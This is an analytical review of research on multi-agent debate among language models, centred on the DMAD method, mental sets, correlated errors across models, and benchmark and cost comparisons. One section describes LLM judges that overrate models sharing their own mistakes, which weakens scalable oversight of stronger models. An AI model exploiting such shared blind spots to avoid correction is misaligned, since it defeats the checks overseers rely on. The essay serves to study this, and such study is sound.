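Haq and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the models have mental sets, citing the extra steps they took when prompted to work step by step. Their data do not support this conclusion, because a prompt that asks for steps will produce them whether or not the models have a habit.

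The experiment could hardly have detected a mental set, because it had only six sums per condition and three of the twelve printed answers are wrong. For example, the key gives 11 for 15 + 3 + 9 = 13 + ?, but the answer is 14. If the researchers graded with that key, a perfect model would score four out of six on the shortcut sums and five out of six on the others. Those are the highest scores they report, and GPT-4o reached them in every step-by-step condition, so it may have solved every sum in those conditions.

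### Red herrings and altered puzzles

Habits from training are harder to study because nobody can test the same model without its training. Researchers have instead written problems designed to elicit a familiar but wrong response.

An early study, *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues, 2023), used puzzles from the British quiz show *Only Connect*, in which contestants sort sixteen clues into four groups. The puzzles contain red herrings. In one puzzle, Churchill, Marx and Castro look like a group of historical figures but do not belong together. Contestants solved 285 of 494 puzzles, while GPT-4 solved seven at best. When the researchers swapped groups at random between puzzles, which broke up many of the red herrings, GPT-4's best score rose to 68. On a simpler set of word categories with no red herrings, it solved up to 471.

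The random swap is the more useful comparison because it kept the original groups. GPT-4 still failed on 86% of those puzzles, so red herrings were only part of its difficulty. Many groups depend on British trivia, which the simpler set also removed. These results are now mainly of historical interest because they come from a March 2023 model that answered without step-by-step reasoning.

Later work tested reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, and found that red herrings can mislead them too. In *MultiZebraLogic* (2025), adding five red herrings to a set of larger logic puzzles lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini by about 15 percentage points (±7). This drop doesn't necessarily show fixed thinking, because a distracting clue can also mislead a solver that has no habitual method.

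Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, came closer to testing habit. They altered 84 competition mathematics problems and wrote 80 variations on famous puzzles so that the well-known solutions no longer worked. One puzzle is about a pair of permanently infertile rabbits, whose number never changes. A reasoning model read "permanently" as "temporarily" and produced the Fibonacci sequence, the answer to the famous version.

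For four models, the researchers could switch the long reasoning on and off. The AIME is a mathematics contest for high-school students.

| Accuracy (%) | Puzzles, reasoning off | Puzzles, reasoning on | Altered AIME, off | Altered AIME, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7 | 37.2 | 43.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5 | 38.0 | 42.7 | 20.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3 | 52.8 | 50.7 | 46.7 |
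| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9 | 65.6 | 52.2 | 46.1 |

The two Qwen models did much worse with long reasoning. Gemini's differences were within the margin of error, as was Claude's difference on the AIME problems. The most telling result came from cutting Qwen3-32B's reasoning short, which raised its accuracy on the altered AIME problems from 29.6% to 51.5% but lowered it on the originals from 72.8% to 28.7%. Extra reasoning helped with familiar problems but hurt when a familiar-looking problem needed a different approach, as one would expect from a mental set.

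Correcting misprints is often helpful, so some of the failures may come from treating an odd condition in a well-known problem as a misprint. One of three added notes about following the question as written raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the altered AIME problems to 42.7%, still far below its score on the originals.

*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) seems to contradict these results. On 149 altered puzzles, the reasoning model o3 got 59.7% right and GPT-4o only 29.5%. But o3 is also newer and may simply be better at puzzles, so it could score higher even if long reasoning sometimes leads it back to the famous solution.

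*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) tests language models and physicians on 100 medical questions written around misleading cues. One describes a patient on blood thinners, which suggests a brain bleed, but also mentions that the patient has no brain. Five physicians averaged 66%. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 52%, and DeepSeek-V3, which lacks reasoning training, scored 50%. The researchers compared these scores with results on a standard medical benchmark rather than on ordinary versions of the same questions, so it is hard to tell whether the models erred out of habit or lacked common sense.

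Other studies looked at when a model settles on an approach. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) proposes that models lock onto one line of reasoning too early. Its evidence, a measure of how widely attention spreads inside one model, Qwen3-8B, can't establish the cause. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) used logic puzzles with several valid solutions, for which models tend to default to one. In three models' written reasoning, commitment to the final solution grew gradually, with a jump when the model first tried out an assignment.

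*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found that changing one of the first words of a model's reasoning, such as "Okay" to "Let", could greatly change the reasoning's length and accuracy. The choice of strategy was related to irrelevant wording rather than to the structure of the problem. If one word can redirect a model, the model probably doesn't have a single fixed way of thinking, though it may still choose poorly among the ways it has.

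### Counting mental-set problems in debates

None of these experiments involved debate. Liu and colleagues looked for mental sets in debates between three copies of GPT-4o-mini, using 700 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. All three agents used the same method in each debate: chain-of-thought prompting in one, step-back prompting in another and writing programs in the third.

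The researchers defined a mental-set problem for a method as one that all three agents using that method get wrong in both rounds, but that at least one agent in another method's debate gets right. They then counted how many of these problems DMAD solved, with one agent using each method.

| | Chain-of-thought | Step-back | Program-of-thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental-set problems for this method | 70 | 87 | 67 |
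| Solved by chain-of-thought debate | 0 | 45 | 46 |
| Solved by step-back debate | 28 | 0 | 31 |
| Solved by program-of-thoughts debate | 49 | 51 | 0 |
| Solved by DMAD | 48 | 60 | 49 |

The definition guarantees that another method solves every problem on the list, and it also produces the zeros, but Liu and colleagues take these counts as proof of a connection between the models' reasoning and the mental set. Only the last row is unaffected by this selection, because DMAD's results were not used to choose the problems. On the 70 problems that chain-of-thought missed, DMAD did no better than the debate in which every agent wrote programs.

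The larger difficulty is that a second attempt can succeed by luck. Suppose a chain-of-thought debate has an even chance of solving each of 100 hard problems. It will miss about 50, and an identical debate will then solve about 25 of those. Showing that the change of method matters would require rerunning the same method on the problems it missed and counting how many it solves. Liu and colleagues report no such count, although they ran their MATH comparison three times and so probably had the data.

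The counts limit how much luck can explain. Of the 70 problems that chain-of-thought missed, step-back solved 28 and program-of-thoughts solved 49. These add up to 77, so both methods must have solved seven of the problems. The same calculation for the other columns gives 125 different problems across the lists. Two of the three debates solved each of 26 problems, and only one debate solved each of the other 99, so two quite different methods failed on most mental-set problems.

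If the method made no difference, all four debates would have the same chance on any given problem. DMAD would then be no more likely than any other debate to succeed alongside one successful debate, and it should have solved at most about 26 of the 99 problems. The last row of the table implies that it solved at least 66. If the debates were separate runs, luck alone is a poor explanation, and the choice of methods probably mattered.

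That is good evidence that different methods lead to different mistakes, but it is not evidence of a mental set, because the prompts told the agents which method to use. It is as if Luchins had ordered people to apply the long formula. Agents that write programs also have a computer to do their arithmetic, so habit may not explain why they succeed where the others make mistakes. A test of habit would let the model choose its own method and check whether it persists with an unsuitable one.

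A second measure in the same paper has a similar gap. Liu and colleagues ran each of three methods three times without debate and found that 86.6% of the problems were solved by at least one of the nine attempts. They did not compare this with nine attempts by a single method, which would also solve more problems than three attempts would.

### Why copies fail together

Copies of a model can make mistakes on the same questions even without a fixed habit of thinking. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) attributes the correlated errors in one model's repeated answers to differences in difficulty between questions. Under a standard formula, the votes of N agents whose errors have an average correlation of ρ count as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent votes. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) calculates that eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 count as 2.6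 independent ones. Its attempt to lower the correlation by giving voters different strategies did not work on competition mathematics.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates random error from shared error. In the study, 15 small models made rough numerical estimates. After subtracting a model's average error on each question, the researchers found that the remaining errors of its copies were almost uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.010 and +0.032. The copies varied independently around the same wrong estimate, so using more of them would reduce the random error but not the shared error.

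Using different models helped surprisingly little. Thirty estimates from different models were worth about 1.65 independent ones, and models from the same family were not clearly more correlated with each other than unrelated models were. The paper lists similar training text, features of the questions and mistakes in the answer key as possible causes.

### Different models, same wrong answers

Measuring this overlap takes some care, because accurate models agree often just by being right. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with a measure that they named Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). It takes the agreement between two models, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and divides the result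 by the most that agreement could exceed chance:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option, averaged over all questions. Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree if they spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models are each right on 70% of questions with four options. By chance, both are right 49% of the time and pick the same wrong option 3% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 ÷ 3), so chance agreement is 52%. If they actually agree on 76%, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.5. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 is the maximum. An older measure, error consistency, counted two models as agreeing whenever both were wrong, even if they gave different wrong answers.

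Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty did not seem to explain the trend, since similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, which is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, the figure for 349 models was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

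They then estimated how much various features added to this agreement. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points and sharing an architecture added 7.6. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, while pairs in which both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often. Picking models from different companies therefore removes only a small part of the overlap, especially among the best models.

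Some of this agreement may not reflect a shared weakness. Kim and colleagues note that some wrong options are closer to the truth than others, so good models may prefer the closer ones. A faulty answer key would have a similar effect, because models that know the right answer would all be marked wrong for giving it. Errors in the key would matter most for the strongest models, which make few real mistakes.

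Studies from 2026 report overlap in newer models and other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and contrasted this with 0.1 to 0.3 among people, a range taken from earlier research rather than from the same questions. Much of the 0.77 could come from surprising events, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens.

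*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared mistakes affect a majority vote. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so a debate among these models would nearly always include the right answer, and the difficulty would be recognising it.

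*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models and found that all of them failed on 16 of 480 questions, or 3.3%. A standard calculation from the average correlation between pairs of models predicted that they would all fail on only 0.1%. The gap remained when the group included only one model from each provider. Averages over pairs can therefore obscure how often every available model fails on the same question.

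### When the supervisor shares the mistake

Shared mistakes are a particular problem when one model supervises another. If both models treat the same false claim as true, the supervising model will not correct it.

Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark answers that 39 other models had written in their own words. The judges marked each answer right or wrong without an answer key, and they gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. After the researchers corrected for the models' accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time on multiple-choice versions of the questions and Llama 51%.

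Goel and colleagues describe this as a bias towards similar models, but it can occur without any preference for familiar answers. Kim and colleagues show that shared errors alone can produce it. They used a judge's own answers as the answer key, so any model that made the same mistake as the judge got credit for it. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models related to them, and underrated more accurate ones. Such a judge is least reliable when rating models stronger than itself, which are the models scalable oversight is meant to supervise.

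A panel of judges protects against mistakes less than its size suggests. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), six leading models judged which of two responses was better. They averaged 89% accuracy on one benchmark, but their errors were so similar that the six votes were equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones. Judges from different providers had an error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini.

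The correlation between a leading model and a weaker open-weight one was only 0.07. A less capable judge may therefore catch mistakes that a panel of the best models would miss. But it also makes more mistakes itself, and the panels with the most independent evidence did not always have the most accurate majority vote.

Differences between models also help when a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger models' average accuracy rose by 7.4 percentage points from 75.1%, and they ended up more accurate than their supervisors. They gained more on tasks where the two models' mistakes had been less alike. The correlation between similarity of mistakes and gain was weaker, at −0.35, after correcting for the difference in accuracy.

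All these findings about supervision are correlations. To show that similarity itself causes the trouble, researchers would need to make a model less similar without making it less capable, which Goel and colleagues consider an open problem. The judges in these studies also saw only finished answers, with no opponent to object to them. But if the opponent is a copy of the model that made the mistake, it may well share the error and raise no objection.

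## The experiment that gave each agent a different reasoning method

Liu and colleagues tested DMAD, which gives each agent a different reasoning method, on questions about mathematics, science and pictures. DMAD usually scored slightly higher than the best debate in which every agent used the same method, but it used more computation than most of the methods it was compared with, and one of its agents could run code on the mathematics problems. These results support a weaker claim than the one in the abstract of their paper, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in April 2025, that DMAD "consistently outperforms other methods".

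### How a debate runs

Most of the experiments use three agents and two rounds.

1. Each agent receives the question and the prompt for its method. It writes out its working and then an answer.
2. The software that runs the debate packs the question and each agent's working and answer into a message. It adds all three messages to every agent's history, with the agent's own message first.
3. Each agent reads its history and answers again, still using its own method.
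4. After the last round, a vote decides. If the answers are free text, which a program cannot easily count, the model acts as judge and picks the best of the three solutions.

Messages stay in the history, so an agent reads three earlier solutions in round two, six in round three and twelve in round five. Apart from the reasoning methods, the procedure is the same as that of Du and colleagues, so the researchers could compare DMAD with ordinary debate by changing only the prompts.

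For mathematics, the agents use the three methods from the triangle example: chain-of-thought, step-back and program-of-thoughts prompting. When an agent writes a program, the software runs it and adds the result to the message. The agent labelled chain-of-thought actually gets a plain prompt. The researchers chose this because both text models worked step by step even when they tried to make them give only an answer, and because the plain prompt scored 67.3% on MATH, compared with 65.1% for a chain-of-thought prompt with a worked example.

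Questions about pictures need other methods. One agent gets a plain prompt. Another uses compositional chain-of-thought, first writing a scene graph, which is a structured list of the relevant objects in the picture, their features and how they relate. The third uses duty-distinct chain-of-thought, which splits the question into sub-questions and answers those first.

### A cubic equation

One of the printed debates is about this equation from MATH:

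(x/3)³ − 3x² + 81x − 729 = 25 + 2(5)(3) + 9

The right side adds up to 64. The left side is (x/3 − 9)³ multiplied out. So x/3 − 9 is the cube root of 64, which is 4, and x is 39.

In the first round, the chain-of-thought agent multiplied everything by 27 to clear the fraction, searched for simple solutions and answered 81. The step-back agent listed general principles about cubic equations, followed much the same plan and answered 9. The program-writing agent used a few lines of Python to pass the equation to SymPy, an algebra library, which returned 39 and two complex numbers. In the second round, all three agents gave 39, and the program-writing agent changed its code to discard the complex solutions.

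Debate failed when all three agents used chain-of-thought. They first answered 81, 81 and 37, then all answered 81 in the next two rounds. Substituting 81 into the left side of the equation gives 5,832, so a quick check would have exposed the mistake. A debate among three step-back agents also failed.

Liu and colleagues present this as a case of breaking a mental set. But in the working they print, no agent notices the cube, the change of view that would make the problem easy. The right answer came from executed code, so DMAD had added a tool as well as a reasoning method. To separate the effects of the two, the researchers would have had to give the other agents SymPy as well. The chain-of-thought agent wrote in round two that it was "merging results from all methods", though the other two methods had produced 81 and 9. It may have just trusted the code's answer, which was sensible here.

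Writing a program was not always the best method. In another problem printed in the paper, the program gave a wrong answer while the other two agents were right, and the program-writing agent corrected itself after reading their solutions. When all three agents wrote programs, they never solved that problem.

Two of the picture examples illustrate the idea better because they involve no code. In one, a label gives the price of pork belly as 9.80 after a 30% discount, and the question asks for the original price, which is 14. The plain agent and the scene-graph agent both answered 9.80. The agent that split up the question took account of the discount, and the others then corrected their answers. When three plain agents debated instead, they repeated 9.80 for five rounds.

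The other example asks which of two pairs of magnets has the weaker force between them. All three agents first chose the wrong pair. They knew that the force weakens with distance, but only the scene-graph agent had written down the distances, 2 inches and 1 inch. All three chose the right pair after reading each other's solutions, whereas a vote on their first answers would have picked the wrong one. Liu and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate DMAD, so only the benchmark scores can show how often it helps.

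### The scores

The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70B on 700 MATH problems, a hundred from each of seven subjects, and on the 448 science questions of GPQA. On GPQA they used only two methods, dropping program-writing because few of the questions are pure calculation. They also tested a smaller model, Llama-3-8B, on MATH, and gave GPT-4o-mini an abstract-algebra exam from MMLU. For that exam they replaced program-writing with least-to-most prompting, which has a model solve simpler parts of a problem first.

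The researchers tested LLaVA-1.6-13B, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o on questions about images. They took 2,017 school science questions with images from ScienceQA and tested GPT-4o on a sample of 100. MM-Vet has open-ended questions about images, and GPT-4 graded the answers. LLaVA produced too much nonsense in MM-Vet debates for the researchers to include it.

The most informative comparison is with debates in which all three agents share one method, because these have the same number of agents and rounds as DMAD. The table shows the average and best results of those debates alongside DMAD's results.

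| Accuracy or score (%) | Same-method debates, average | Best same-method debate | DMAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, MATH | 67.9 | 69.9 (chain-of-thought) | 70.4 |
| Llama-3-70B, MATH | 45.7 | 46.6 (programs) | 46.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 25.3 | 26.1 (chain-of-thought) | 26.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini, GPQA | 40.3 | 40.4 (chain-of-thought) | 41.9 |
| Llama-3-70B, GPQA | 39.1 | 39.5 (step-back) | 41.1 |
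| GPT-4o-mini, abstract algebra | 75.2 | 79.0 (step-back) | 79.7 |
| LLaVA, ScienceQA | 70.3 | 72.1 (plain) | 72.8 |
| Gemini, ScienceQA | 85.4 | 86.7 (sub-questions) | 85.6 |
| GPT-4o, ScienceQA | 93.0 | 95.0 (sub-questions) | 95.0 |
| Gemini, MM-Vet | 68.3 | 70.3 (plain) | 71.4 |
| GPT-4o, MM-Vet | 77.9 | 78.3 (scene graph) | 79.3 |

The MATH and algebra scores are averages of three runs. With GPT-4o-mini, DMAD scored 70.4% (±0.95) on MATH and chain-of-thought debate scored 69.9% (±0.93). With Llama-3-70B, DMAD scored 46.8% (±1.43) and program-writing debate scored 46.6% (±0.35). These leads are about four problems out of 700 for GPT-4o-mini and one or two for Llama, less than the scores varied between runs. The paper's main results are from a single run, in which program-writing debate with Llama beat DMAD by 46.4% to 45.7%. DMAD's clearest lead on MATH was with the small Llama model,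 26.9% (±0.40) to 26.1% (±0.42), a difference of only five or six problems.

On GPQA with GPT-4o-mini, DMAD answered seven more questions correctly than the best same-method debate. With Llama-3-70B, it tied with Meta-Reasoning Prompting, which has a single model pick a method for each question.

Gemini's results on MM-Vet come closest to showing the intended benefit of DMAD. On questions involving mathematics, debate among plain agents scored 65.8 and debate among sub-question agents scored 88.5. On questions about recognising things in the picture, the plain agents scored higher, 66.5 to 62.3. DMAD scored 88.5 and 65.5, matching the better method on mathematics and falling one point short of it on recognition.

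On ScienceQA, Gemini did best when every agent split the question into sub-questions, scoring 86.66% against 85.57% for DMAD. A single answer by the sub-question method, with no debate, scored 86.02%, which was also higher than DMAD's score from six answers by a mixture of methods.

DMAD beat the best same-method debate in nine of the eleven rows, tied in one and lost in one. Most of the leads are small, but they are still some evidence for DMAD, because its single score was compared with the highest score among the same-method debates. The rows share models and questions, so they are not eleven independent confirmations.

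### What the rivals were allowed

The comparisons with methods other than debate are harder to interpret. Self-consistency used three samples per question, while DMAD generated six answers, three of which the agents wrote after reading the other three. A later paper, *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* (2026), compares a debate between three agents over two rounds with self-consistency using six samples.

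The experiment had no self-consistency baseline on MM-Vet, because free-text answers can't be decided by a simple majority vote. The main results list scores under that name, but they are identical to the appendix's scores for single answers. GPT-4o's rise from 72.0 to 79.3 is therefore the difference between using one answer and using six answers and a judge. Letting the judge choose among three plain first-round answers was enough to raise the score to 74.8.

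On MATH, GPT-4o-mini scored 62.4% with the persona debate of Liang and colleagues, below the 67.3% it scored with a single answer. It scored 62.1% with Self-Contrast, in which a model compares solutions by several methods and revises them until they agree. Self-Contrast used the same three methods as DMAD, so the result evidently depended on how the model combined the methods, not only on having several.

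### More rounds, more methods, less working

The researchers continued some of the debates for five rounds. The table compares DMAD with ordinary debate between plain agents.

| Round | LLaVA, ScienceQA: DMAD | Plain | Gemini, ScienceQA: DMAD | Plain | Gemini, MM-Vet: DMAD | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3 | 71.2 | 84.6 | 84.2 | 65.7 | 66.2 |
| 2 | 72.8 | 72.1 | 85.6 | 84.8 | 71.4 | 70.3 |
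| 3 | 67.0 | 72.1 | 85.6 | 85.3 | 72.7 | 69.8 |
| 4 | 63.8 | 70.9 | 85.5 | 85.3 | 72.9 | 70.5 |
| 5 | 63.8 | 67.1 | 85.5 | 85.4 | 73.0 | 70.5 |

LLaVA's score fell from 72.78% in round two to 63.76% in round four, below the 69.76% it got from a single plain answer. LLaVA is a small model that could not handle long inputs, and it wrote more and more nonsense as the debate history grew. Its performance declined faster with DMAD than with ordinary debate because scene graphs and sub-questions make the history longer. Gemini did not have this problem, and its MM-Vet score kept rising slightly with DMAD but hardly changed after round two with ordinary debate.

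Liu and colleagues emphasise that two rounds of DMAD can beat five rounds of ordinary debate. With Gemini this is true on both benchmarks, but on ScienceQA DMAD won by two or three questions out of 2,017, and the debate it beat used the plain prompt. Sub-question agents scored 86.6% in their first round, higher than DMAD scored in any round.

They also report that accuracy tends to rise with the number of methods. On ScienceQA, LLaVA scored between 70.6% and 71.4% with two methods and 72.8% with all three. Gemini scored 86.1% with its best pair, scene graphs and sub-questions, but adding the plain agent lowered this to 85.6%. Each method has its own agent, so a third method also adds a third voter and two more answers. The larger group might have improved even if the new agent had used one of the existing methods.

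In another test, the agents gave only their final answers in the second round, without their working. LLaVA's accuracy fell from 72.8% to 71.1%, Gemini's from 85.57% to 85.47%, and GPT-4o's from 95% to 94%, a difference of one question. Liu and colleagues conclude that the working is necessary, but Gemini lost only two questions out of 2,017, which is too few to matter much. The test may understate the value of explanations, though, because the ScienceQA prompt asks for a reason with each answer. The agents probably dropped their scene graphs and sub-questions but still gave reasons.

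### A measure of diversity

To measure how much a group of methods differ, Liu and colleagues gave each method three attempts at every MATH problem, without debate, and calculated:

diversity = (problems solved at least once by any method in the group) / (all problems)

The table gives this measure of coverage for four groups of three methods, along with DMAD's accuracy where the researchers tested it.

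| Methods | Coverage, GPT-4o-mini | DMAD accuracy, GPT-4o-mini | Coverage, Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought, step-back, programs | 86.6% | 70.4% (±0.95) | 72.9% |
| Chain-of-thought, least-to-most, programs | 86.4% | 70.1% (±0.65) | 66.0% |
| Least-to-most, step-back, programs | 85.6% | 68.3% (±2.13) | 63.9% |
| Chain-of-thought, least-to-most, step-back | 84.7% | 68.0% (±1.83) | 67.4% |

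Ranking the four groups by DMAD's accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by coverage. This is weak evidence, because there are only four groups and their coverage differs by less than two points. Coverage also depends on the methods' accuracy, not just their diversity. If one method solves 90% of the problems and two others solve only problems that it also solves, their combined coverage is 90%. Three methods that each solve a different quarter of the problems are far more diverse, but their combined coverage is 75%.

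In the last row, DMAD without the program-writing agent scored 68.0%, below the 69.9% of a debate in which all three agents used chain-of-thought. On these problems, giving the agents different ways to reason in words did not help and may have hurt. The third row shows that programs were not enough either. Both groups that passed 70% combined the model's normal way of working with an agent that could compute. This suggests that much of DMAD's success on MATH came from adding computation to a model that already reasoned well, although the variation between runs is too large to be sure. Some later tests leave out the program-writing agent. *AgentPSO* (2026), for instance, uses DMAD as a baseline with chain-of-thought, step-back prompting and two kinds of self-review.

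### The cost

Running DMAD on the 700 MATH problems with GPT-4o-mini cost $2.04 and used 6.3 million tokens, the word fragments by which providers charge.

| GPT-4o-mini on MATH | Tokens (millions) | Cost | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency, chain-of-thought | 1.5 | $0.78 | 68.6 |
| Debate, programs | 3.1 | $1.02 | 67.8 |
| Debate, chain-of-thought | 4.4 | $1.51 | 69.9 |
| DMAD | 6.3 | $2.04 | 70.4 |
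| Debate, step-back | 11.1 | $3.54 | 66.1 |

DMAD uses one agent for each reasoning method, so it cost about as much as the average of the three same-method debates. It cost 36% more than chain-of-thought debate and scored half a point higher. For the price of DMAD, self-consistency could have used nearly eight chain-of-thought samples per problem instead of three.

On ScienceQA with Gemini, where the researchers counted words instead of tokens, DMAD used 4.1 million words in two rounds and plain debate used 2.1 million. By round five, the totals were 15.4 million for DMAD and 6.9 million for plain debate. Liu and colleagues point out that two rounds of DMAD used fewer words than five rounds of plain debate and were slightly more accurate. Three rounds of plain debate used 3.6 million words, which is closer to the total for two rounds of DMAD, and scored 85.3%, with about five fewer correct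 answers than DMAD.

Stopping early would save much of this. When the debate ended as soon as two agents agreed, DMAD needed an average of 1.08 rounds and scored 84.9%, only a little above a vote on the first answers. The researchers also tried waiting for all three to agree, and report an average of 4.99 rounds for DMAD, against 1.11 for plain debate. The DMAD figure can hardly be right. Used alone, each of the three methods answered at least 84% of the questions correctly. If the agents did as well in the debates, all three gave the correct answer in round one, and so agreed, on more than half of the questions, and the average could be no higher than about 2.8 rounds. The software probably failed to recognise matching answers.

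### Nobody knows the best method in advance

Splitting up the question worked best for Gemini on ScienceQA, but Liu and colleagues reasonably reply that nobody could have known this without running the test. In their results, the best single method varied by model and subject. It was chain-of-thought for GPT-4o-mini on MATH, programs for Llama-3-70B on the same problems, and step-back prompting for abstract algebra. On the algebra exam, chain-of-thought debate scored 72.3%, while DMAD scored 79.7%. Over the eleven rows, DMAD scored about two points higher on average than the average same-method debate, which is the score one would expect from picking a method at random.

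The models were not good at choosing a reasoning method themselves either. With Meta-Reasoning Prompting, GPT-4o-mini scored 65.0% on MATH, lower than when it used chain-of-thought on every problem.

The argument is weaker for anyone who has many questions of the same kind and knows the answers to some of them. A few hundred such questions would be enough to notice a seven-point difference between methods. Finding a difference of one or two points could take thousands, but then choosing the wrong method lowers accuracy only slightly. DMAD makes most sense for people who ask many different kinds of questions and have no answers to test against.

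Voting on answers from several reasoning methods might make a debate unnecessary. DMAD's first round is a small version of this, and with Gemini on ScienceQA it scored 84.6%, one point less than the full debate. With LLaVA, the second round added two and a half points, but it also doubled the number of answers. Liu and colleagues did not test a vote among six independent answers, two from each method, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gain came from agents reading each other's work.

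Mixing methods also protects against a bad one only if the agents using it don't mislead the others. In their conference slides, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that wrong answers easily sway agents from right ones. They also list the high overhead, and leave open how agents could choose the most suitable method for each question. In the paper, they add that DMAD cannot help when every method fails. In one example, the agents had to judge from a picture whether an apple was organic. The code on its sticker, 94131, begins with the 9 that marks organic produce, but no agent recognised this in either round.

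### Tests by other researchers

Li, Duan and colleagues (*M3MAD-Bench*, 2026) ran DMAD's official code on 13 benchmarks, with up to 500 questions from each. The table gives some of their results for GPT-4o-mini, one of the models Liu and colleagues had used. Self-consistency used five samples, ordinary debate used three agents and two rounds, and DMAD used three agents and three rounds.

| Accuracy (%), GPT-4o-mini | One plain answer | Self-consistency | Ordinary debate | DMAD |
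|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 75.4 | 80.6 | 81.4 | 75.4 |
| GPQA | 39.5 | 43.3 | 38.1 | 30.3 |
| Average of seven text benchmarks | 66.2 | 68.2 | 68.7 | 64.9 |
| Pathology images (PathVQA) | 39.6 | 18.0 | 29.4 | 37.5 |
| Average of six image benchmarks | 44.3 | 39.9 | 43.7 | 44.4 |

On text benchmarks, DMAD scored lower on average than a single plain answer with all five models that Li and colleagues tested. This is partly because they kept the program-writing agent on every text benchmark, including GPQA and the medical exams, where it has little to compute. Liu and colleagues had removed it from GPQA for that reason. Keeping the agent can't explain why DMAD scored six points below ordinary debate on MATH, where programs should help. The third round might have hurt, and the two groups also sampled and graded the problems differently. An independent test with the same model did not reproduce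 DMAD's small lead on MATH.

DMAD did better on images, where it had the highest average with all five models, by margins between 0.1 and 3.0 points. With GPT-4o-mini, though, its average was practically the same as that of a single plain answer. On the pathology questions, mixing methods limited the harm from a bad one. Asking GPT-4o-mini for step-by-step reasoning lowered its accuracy there from 39.6% to 14.4%, and self-consistency had the same problem, but DMAD, which had one plain agent, lost only two points. Li and colleagues suggest that pictures contain several kinds of information, so different methods pick up different parts, while on text questions the extra perspectives are more likely to conflict. That fits the results of Liu and colleagues, whose most convincing gains were on MM-Vet.

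### Newer models

Liu and colleagues used models from 2024. The newest re-test, *Beyond Answer Sharing* (Bao, Du and colleagues, 2026), used models from 2025. It compared DMAD with ordinary debate, using four agents and five rounds for both. None of the four reasoning methods involved writing code, so DMAD could not gain an advantage by using code to do arithmetic.

With the open-weight model Qwen3-30B-A3B, the two kinds of debate tied at 29.6% on 90 AIME problems. DMAD led by 56.1% to 52.9% on the hardest part of GPQA and by 77.3% to 76.5% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The GPQA lead is about six of 198 questions, in a test where scores varied by one or two points between runs. On AIME, DMAD led by less than a point with GPT-4.1-mini (63.5% to 62.9%) and with Qwen3-32B (24.7% to 24.0%). These results favor DMAD more than those of Li and colleagues do,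 and suggest that different reasoning methods can help a little without code, at least on science questions. On competition mathematics, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than any of these, so the older scores are a poor guide to them. Debate has almost nothing to correct when a model already solves nearly every problem in MATH. Many current systems write and run code whenever it seems useful, so assigning one agent to write programs no longer adds a tool that the others lack. LLaVA's collapse is also dated, since newer models can read much longer histories.

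It is less clear whether a prompt can still determine how an agent reasons. GPT-4o-mini kept working step by step even when the researchers tried to stop it. Current reasoning models may work through a problem in their usual way during the long chain of thought before their answer, then present the solution in the assigned form. Three such agents could give one another answers that look different but share a mistake, so a new test of DMAD would have to check the methods the agents actually used as well as their final scores.

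## Later ways of making agents reason differently

DMAD uses the same few reasoning methods for every question, whether or not they suit it. Later designs plan different solutions for each question, give the agents different jobs, or control which answers the agents read. In the papers that introduced them, most of these designs beat ordinary debate. But they add code, checks, training or extra model calls, so a higher score doesn't by itself mean that different reasoning helped.

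### Different plans for each question

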